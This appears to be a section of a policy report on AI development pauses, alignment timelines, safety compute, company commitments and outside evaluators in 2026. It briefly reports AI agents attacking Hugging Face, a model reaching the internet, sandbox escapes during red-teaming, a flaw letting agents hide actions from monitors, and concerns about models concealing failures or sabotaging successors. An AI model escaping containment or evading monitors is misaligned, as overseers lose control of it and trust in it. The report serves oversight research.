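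The front-runner is so willing to pause because, if both states pause, one of them still wins, and each has the same odds as before with no risk of disaster. This applies to a temporary pause that solves the safety problem. A long ban would take the prize away from both states, and the front-runner would lose the most.

Roussel and colleagues think governments increasingly fear a loss of control, but their evidence is mostly polls, open letters and summits from 2023 to 2025. Trump's response to Amodei in September 2026 suggests the American government still values winning more than avoiding that loss. Two of the seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, and the paper has not been peer reviewed.

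A leader might also persuade a reluctant follower to leave the race by sharing some of its technology. Jensen and colleagues describe a model by Stafford and Trager in which a leader that is far enough ahead gains from such a deal, although it would give up part of its lead.

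## What safety work needs and what leading developers have given it

Slowing down makes AI safer only if researchers have enough time and use it well. They disagree by years about how much time they need. In the second half of 2026, leading companies began to pause some of their work and let outsiders inspect it, which gives some evidence of what they do when safety delays them.

*The Pacing of the Frontier* quotes a comment by Drake Thomas, who works at Anthropic, on what he would like people to do with the extra time. He wants much better interpretability, stronger controls on AI systems, thorough investigations of individual incidents, and a large effort to automate alignment research. He also wants independent auditors to get plenty of practice inspecting AI companies. Investigating an incident might take only weeks, but he also wants a much better science of how AI behaviour develops,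 which could take many years and has no obvious end.

### How long alignment might take

Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. Kokotajlo expects the work to take longer. He told 80,000 Hours that aligning superintelligence would probably take more than a year, and that he wasn't sure a decade would be enough. If people did all the research themselves, he would expect a decade to be too short.

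Plan A gives most of the safety research to AIs as capable as the best human experts. Developers would first have to make these AIs honest and cooperative, using interpretability, better training data and redesigned training methods. Kokotajlo finds it plausible that a billion of them, working at 100 times human speed, could solve the problem in a few years. Developers would spend most of the decade safely getting to the point where AIs can do this work.

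The repeated stops and restarts he expects would add up. Some precautions also take time no matter how much money a company has. For example, a safer training method might need more computation, so each run would take longer.

| Who | Time needed | What the estimate assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei | An extra year or two | The aim is to reduce the danger greatly, not to remove it |
| Kokotajlo | About a decade, perhaps more | AI does most of the later research, and developers can first make that AI trustworthy |
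| Lifland | Many years | The aim is to make the risk very small |
| Scher and colleagues | Possibly decades | Nobody knows how to align superintelligence, and using AI to find out is too dangerous |

Part of the disagreement is about the goal, since greatly reducing a risk takes less time than almost eliminating it. The rest is mostly about whether researchers can see their mistakes. If failures show up in tests, a company can fix them one at a time, and a year of fixing would achieve a lot. If models can hide their failures, as Kokotajlo fears, researchers would need to understand how the models work, and nobody knows how long that would take.

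So far, companies have missed failures that were not especially well hidden. OpenAI trained models for months while the models had access to what was effectively a shared message board, and it noticed only after its agents had attacked Hugging Face. This suggests that a company can't assume it will notice each problem in time to fix it. It doesn't show that alignment takes decades, because better monitoring would probably have caught the problem.

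### What a pause of a given length might buy

Gan's model of three racing companies can turn such judgments into numbers. It uses the AI Futures Project's 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed and the project's guess that the chance falls to about 40% if outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it. Gan treats those rules as a 12-month pause at the start of the takeoff period, with safety research continuing during the pause.

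With those inputs, each month of safety research removes about 8% of the remaining danger. The same formula gives the effect of pauses of other lengths (all but the 12-month calculation are the author's own).

| Length of the pause | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| None | 75% |
| 11 days | 74% |
| Six weeks | 71% |
| Seven months | 54% |
| 12 months | 40% |
| Two years | 18% |
| Ten years | 3% |

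The first few rows show how little short pauses achieve in this model. A six-week pause, the length of Anthropic's pretraining delay, lowers the risk of catastrophe by four percentage points. A seven-month pause, the length of the average American lead over China, lowers it by 21 points but still leaves a catastrophe more likely than not. A two-year pause brings the risk below 20%, which fits Amodei's hope of greatly reducing the danger.

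The last row is probably too optimistic. Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at about 15% even under Plan A, which lasts about a decade. Some of that 15% may come from dangers other than misalignment. Gan also assumes that the hundredth month of safety research is as useful as the first, but researchers might stop making progress if they couldn't see their remaining mistakes. All these figures depend on the two starting guesses, which nobody can test.

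### Whether compute can replace time

A company could also do more safety research each month instead of taking more months. In Gan's model, half of safety learning happens without any compute set aside for it, and the other half rises with the square root of safety compute. A company that starts with 5% of its compute on safety would learn 1.5 times as fast if it raised that share to 20%. To learn twice as fast, it would need 45% (author's calculation).

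Under these assumptions, a company that used 27% of its compute for safety over Gan's 18-month takeoff period would end up knowing as much about safety as one that stayed at 5% and paused for 12 months. It would also get much of the pause's protection, because three-quarters of the danger in Gan's example comes in the last three months, when most of the extra learning is done.

If this is right, a company with no lead could do more safety research without losing time. It could keep half its compute on capability research and take the extra safety compute from what it uses to serve customers, though it would lose revenue. But nobody has measured how safety research responds to compute, and the square-root rule is Gan's assumption. A company that gives a fifth of its compute to safety may also have trouble paying for its next data centre.

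Safety work needs people or AIs who know how to use the chips. Carlsmith calls human alignment researchers "too scarce and slow", which is one of his main reasons for wanting AI to do the work. He adds that the amount of time the AIs have will still matter. Someone must decide what they should work on and check that they report their results honestly, which takes longer if the AIs may be deceptive.

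In August 2026, Anthropic reported a study in which automated researchers mitigated all ten of the failures chosen as targets. This suggests a company can use compute to do at least one kind of safety work, fixing known problems, without hiring more people. If the result holds for other failures, extra compute will become a better substitute for extra time.

But somebody had already recognised each failure chosen as a target, and much of the difficulty lies in finding failures that nobody has recognised. Mitigating a failure also only reduces it, which may not be enough for a model with far more power to do harm. Ten successes can't rule out a moderate failure rate on similar problems. If automated researchers failed on one in five, they would still succeed ten times in a row about 11% of the time. The study supports the first stages of a plan like Kokotajlo's more than the last stage, in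 which AIs have to align systems much more capable than themselves.

### Whether safety researchers need the newest models

Anthropic has argued since 2023 that safety research needs frontier models, because some dangers may not appear until models are highly capable. Amodei gives a similar reason for thinking a pause made little sense in 2023. On this view, a company that stays behind to be careful will study models that may be too weak to show those dangers.

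The accidents of 2026 support part of the argument, because a small or old model could not have attacked Hugging Face, so researchers could not have studied that behaviour in one. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) adds that access to even the newest model is not enough if outsiders get it only when the model is finished. Apollo, which tests whether AI systems scheme against their developers, thinks tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face attack because the problem arose much earlier in development. A misaligned model might also do harm inside the company before outsiders test it, for example by corrupting its successor's training.

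The obvious objection is that building frontier models brings the danger closer. METR estimates that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast in October 2026 as they had been up to October 2025. At double the pace, researchers have half as long to study models at each level of capability before the next level arrives, so they would have to learn twice as fast to know as much by then as they did before.

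When a leader should use its lead depends on whether newer models make safety research more productive. Gan's main calculation assumes that a month of research is equally productive whatever models researchers have. If Anthropic is right that productivity rises with the models' capability, a leader should save most of its lead for when models are strongest. That is risky, because a rival may have caught up by then.

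Anthropic can reply that OpenAI and Google would keep advancing without it, so its work may shorten the available time only slightly. This reply is weaker for a company that leads the field or whose methods spread to its rivals. Anthropic cited the risk of such spread when it redacted METR's report.

Safety-minded groups also don't each have to build a frontier model to have access to one. Outside researchers can study another company's model if that company gives them access, and a company that pauses still has a frontier model to study. The need for access is therefore a good reason to have safety researchers inside the leading companies, but a weaker reason to train the next model quickly.

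### What the companies had promised

In July 2023, OpenAI promised to give 20% of the compute it had secured by then to a new team working on superintelligence alignment. It dissolved the team in May 2024. Fortune reported that month, citing people familiar with the team's work, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips and had never provided the 20%.

Even if OpenAI had kept its promise, the share of its compute going to safety would have shrunk quickly, because the promise covered only 20% of the compute secured by mid-2023. If OpenAI's compute has doubled every six months since then (the rate Gan uses in his example), that amount would have been only 0.3% of the company's total by mid-2026 (author's calculation).

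Other promises were about stopping. In August 2026, after the Hugging Face attack, Senator Bernie Sanders wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta and asked them to pause, quoting their own words. His letter, reproduced in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, cites three commitments:

- In 2023, Anthropic said it would stop scaling up its models, or delay releasing them, whenever its safety procedures could not keep up.
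- In 2025, Meta said it would stop developing a model that reached its critical risk threshold if it could not reduce the risk.
- In the same year, OpenAI said it would halt further development at its own critical threshold until it had strong safeguards.

By the time Sanders wrote, two of the three companies had qualified such promises. OpenAI said in its 2025 Preparedness Framework that it might adjust its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable ones. It would first confirm that the danger had changed, and it would announce the adjustment publicly. Anthropic went further in its 2026 policy and no longer promised to pause if it lacked a significant lead.

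Both changes make a company's caution depend on its rivals. They fit the theory that a lead makes safety easier, since the companies openly say that close competition limits what they will promise. But a promise that applies only to a company with a significant lead will rarely apply, because since early 2024 another company has typically passed the leader within about three months. The leader also can't see its rivals' unreleased models, so Anthropic would have to decide for itself whether its lead was significant, with poor information and a financial interest in the answer.

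In August 2026, soon after making its promise, OpenAI invoked its critical threshold for the unreleased GPT-6 Astra. It locked down the model and added precautions, but Altman made clear that he still intended to release it soon. OpenAI can say that this is consistent with its promise, which required a halt only until strong safeguards were in place, but outsiders had no good way to check whether they were.

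### The pauses of 2026

The table lists four occasions on which OpenAI or Anthropic held back work on a model.

| Date | Company | Trigger or stated reason | What it held back | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2026 | OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra and the critical threshold | Access to the unreleased model | Not stated |
| 20 September 2026 | OpenAI | A research model got limited internet access | Reinforcement learning and internal use of frontier models | 11 days |
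| September 2026 | OpenAI | Safety concerns | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra, the successor to GPT-6 Astra | Cancelled, with a newer model released in November |
| 2026 | Anthropic | Improving security and alignment | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks |

OpenAI also lost time to failed training runs, as Parrack points out.

The September pause came after a research model used a configuration error to reach the internet, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI then set teams of AI agents to break out of their restricted environments and repaired the weaknesses they found. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the agents escaped their sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI said none of these routes was easy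 to exploit without its monitors noticing. It resumed training on 1 October, with internet access blocked.

That is a useful result for 11 days' work. One of the flaws, in the widely used compression tool Brotli, could also have exposed systems outside OpenAI. But the company used the pause to build a more secure training environment, not to align the model so that it wouldn't try to escape. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* explains that a secure environment matters most during development because models may not yet have had their safety and alignment training. Alignment is the harder problem, and it needs the months or years that Amodei and Kokotajlo have in mind.

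Containment was still incomplete. On 22 October METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that works on controlling AI systems, reported several more weaknesses from a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI said it had patched all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes.

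The other three cases involved more planning. OpenAI had set its critical threshold in advance, so the August lockdown at least followed a rule. Anthropic's delay came before a training run, when a company can still change its methods easily. But all four cases came in a year of serious accidents at both companies. No leading developer has yet scheduled a long slowdown in advance because it had the time to spare.

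Neither company seems to have lost its position, since each still came first on at least one test in November. OpenAI was outside the top ten on Arena, but a popularity test can't measure how far its pauses set the company back.

Such short pauses could hardly have changed which company led. A leading company had about ten weeks, on average, before a rival passed it, and OpenAI's 11 days would use up less than a sixth of that. How far Anthropic's delay set it back will be clear only when it releases the delayed model. The record so far shows that a leading company can stop for a week or two without much harm, but it provides no evidence about stopping for a year.

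Some observers wanted much more. In August, the safety researcher Geoffrey Irving thought that nobody should be doing capability research at a frontier company, because the situation was so dangerous and one company's halt would make it easier for others to stop. In November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI, alleging 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. He accused the company of putting growth and rapid development ahead of safety. The case might force OpenAI to reveal more about its decisions than it has chosen to publish.

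### How much compute, money and staff go to safety

Outsiders have no reliable figure for the share of a leading company's compute that goes to safety. Gan's 5% is an assumption. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives information about compute as an example of what is too commercially sensitive to share publicly. Without that information, outsiders can't tell whether safety's share is growing or shrinking. Safety work is also hard to define, because making a model follow instructions better improves both its safety and its sales.

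A little more is known about safety funding. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic and the consultancy Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years. For Anthropic, that minimum averages $200 million a year, only 0.3% of its annualized revenue in August 2026 (author's calculation), while its defences against distillation might cost it 5 to 7%. The 0.3% may understate Anthropic's total safety spending, because $1 billion is a minimum and may leave out much of its existing safety research.

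The figures for staff are worse. Tom's Guide repeats a claim from the film *The AI Doc* that more than 20,000 people work on AGI while fewer than 200 focus specifically on AI safety. The film must be defining safety work narrowly, and its rough count is weak evidence. Audited figures from each company, using the same definition, would be far more useful.

### Whether the companies let the evaluators in

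In September 2026, Amodei and Altman promised to give outside evaluators about the same access as employees. Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun to do so with METR. Six METR employees received company computers, office space and access to systems broadly comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. METR can publish its assessments without prior approval, and Anthropic can remove only certain kinds of information, such as customer data and some details of a model's design.

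METR's November report on the speed of Anthropic's research shows how much such terms matter. Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the report, and it did so heavily. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, say that Anthropic had made redactions, and list much of the important evidence it could not discuss. Readers know that evidence is missing but can't judge it. Work on the report probably began in August, before Anthropic announced the more generous October terms.

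Anthropic's other evaluators include SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, and Accenture. The choice of Accenture is harder to defend because Anthropic pays it directly for the work and the two companies already run a joint business group. Several evaluators had argued in an open letter that an evaluator should have no other significant business with the company it assesses. Anthropic lists independence as a requirement and says evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company.

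OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Four organisations have separate tasks:

- Apollo Research will look for signs that models try to undermine their own alignment or the controls on them.
- Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.
- METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run.
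- Transluce will check OpenAI's alignment tests for gaps.

These are serious tasks, and the assessors can see unfinished models, source code and training data where a task requires it. The tasks address the weakness that Apollo identified, because the assessors can find problems before a model is complete. But the time is limited. Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot.

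The four organisations also have less access than an employee does. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of them seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages (quoted in Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo's team, Apollo must tell OpenAI before they have a substantive conversation, which could discourage employees who have something awkward to report.

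OpenAI replied that the industry has no standards yet for this kind of assessment, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them over time. Tomek Korbak, one of three safety employees OpenAI had recently fired, was not persuaded. He had been the technical contact for the outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and he called Altman's September promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to abandon quietly.

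*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) praised the choice of organisations but concluded that the programme did not meet Altman's commitment. That seems right. By the end of November, Anthropic had largely kept its promise with at least one independent evaluator, while OpenAI had started a narrower, temporary version. Apollo did secure the right to explain publicly what it could not examine, so its reports should at least show the gaps.

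### The White House Accord

Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. It is one page long and voluntary, as Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) explains. The companies agreed to four layers of protection:

1. Internal controls on models during training and use, covering hacking and biological and chemical threats.
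2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and fixes problems.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator that tests them independently.
4. A committee of independent board members that reviews the audits and enforces repairs.

The Accord has no formal enforcement mechanism. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) reports that Trump called it "morally binding" and that there are doubts about how strict and clear the controls are. A company that ignored its promise might still face an investigation under existing consumer-protection law, since the Federal Trade Commission has opened such an investigation into several AI companies.

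The companies had carried out only part of the Accord by early December. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists the dates they agreed on with administration officials at a meeting on 3 December. By 31 December, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce how it will put the controls in place. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards and will "aim" to have its board committee meet. OpenAI and Anthropic were ahead on the third layer because both already had outside evaluators at work.

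Deadlines make it possible to see who has complied, and a board committee that enforced repairs could delay a dangerous model. But a company could meet every deadline without slowing down, because the Accord does not limit the speed of development or require a minimum share of compute for safety.
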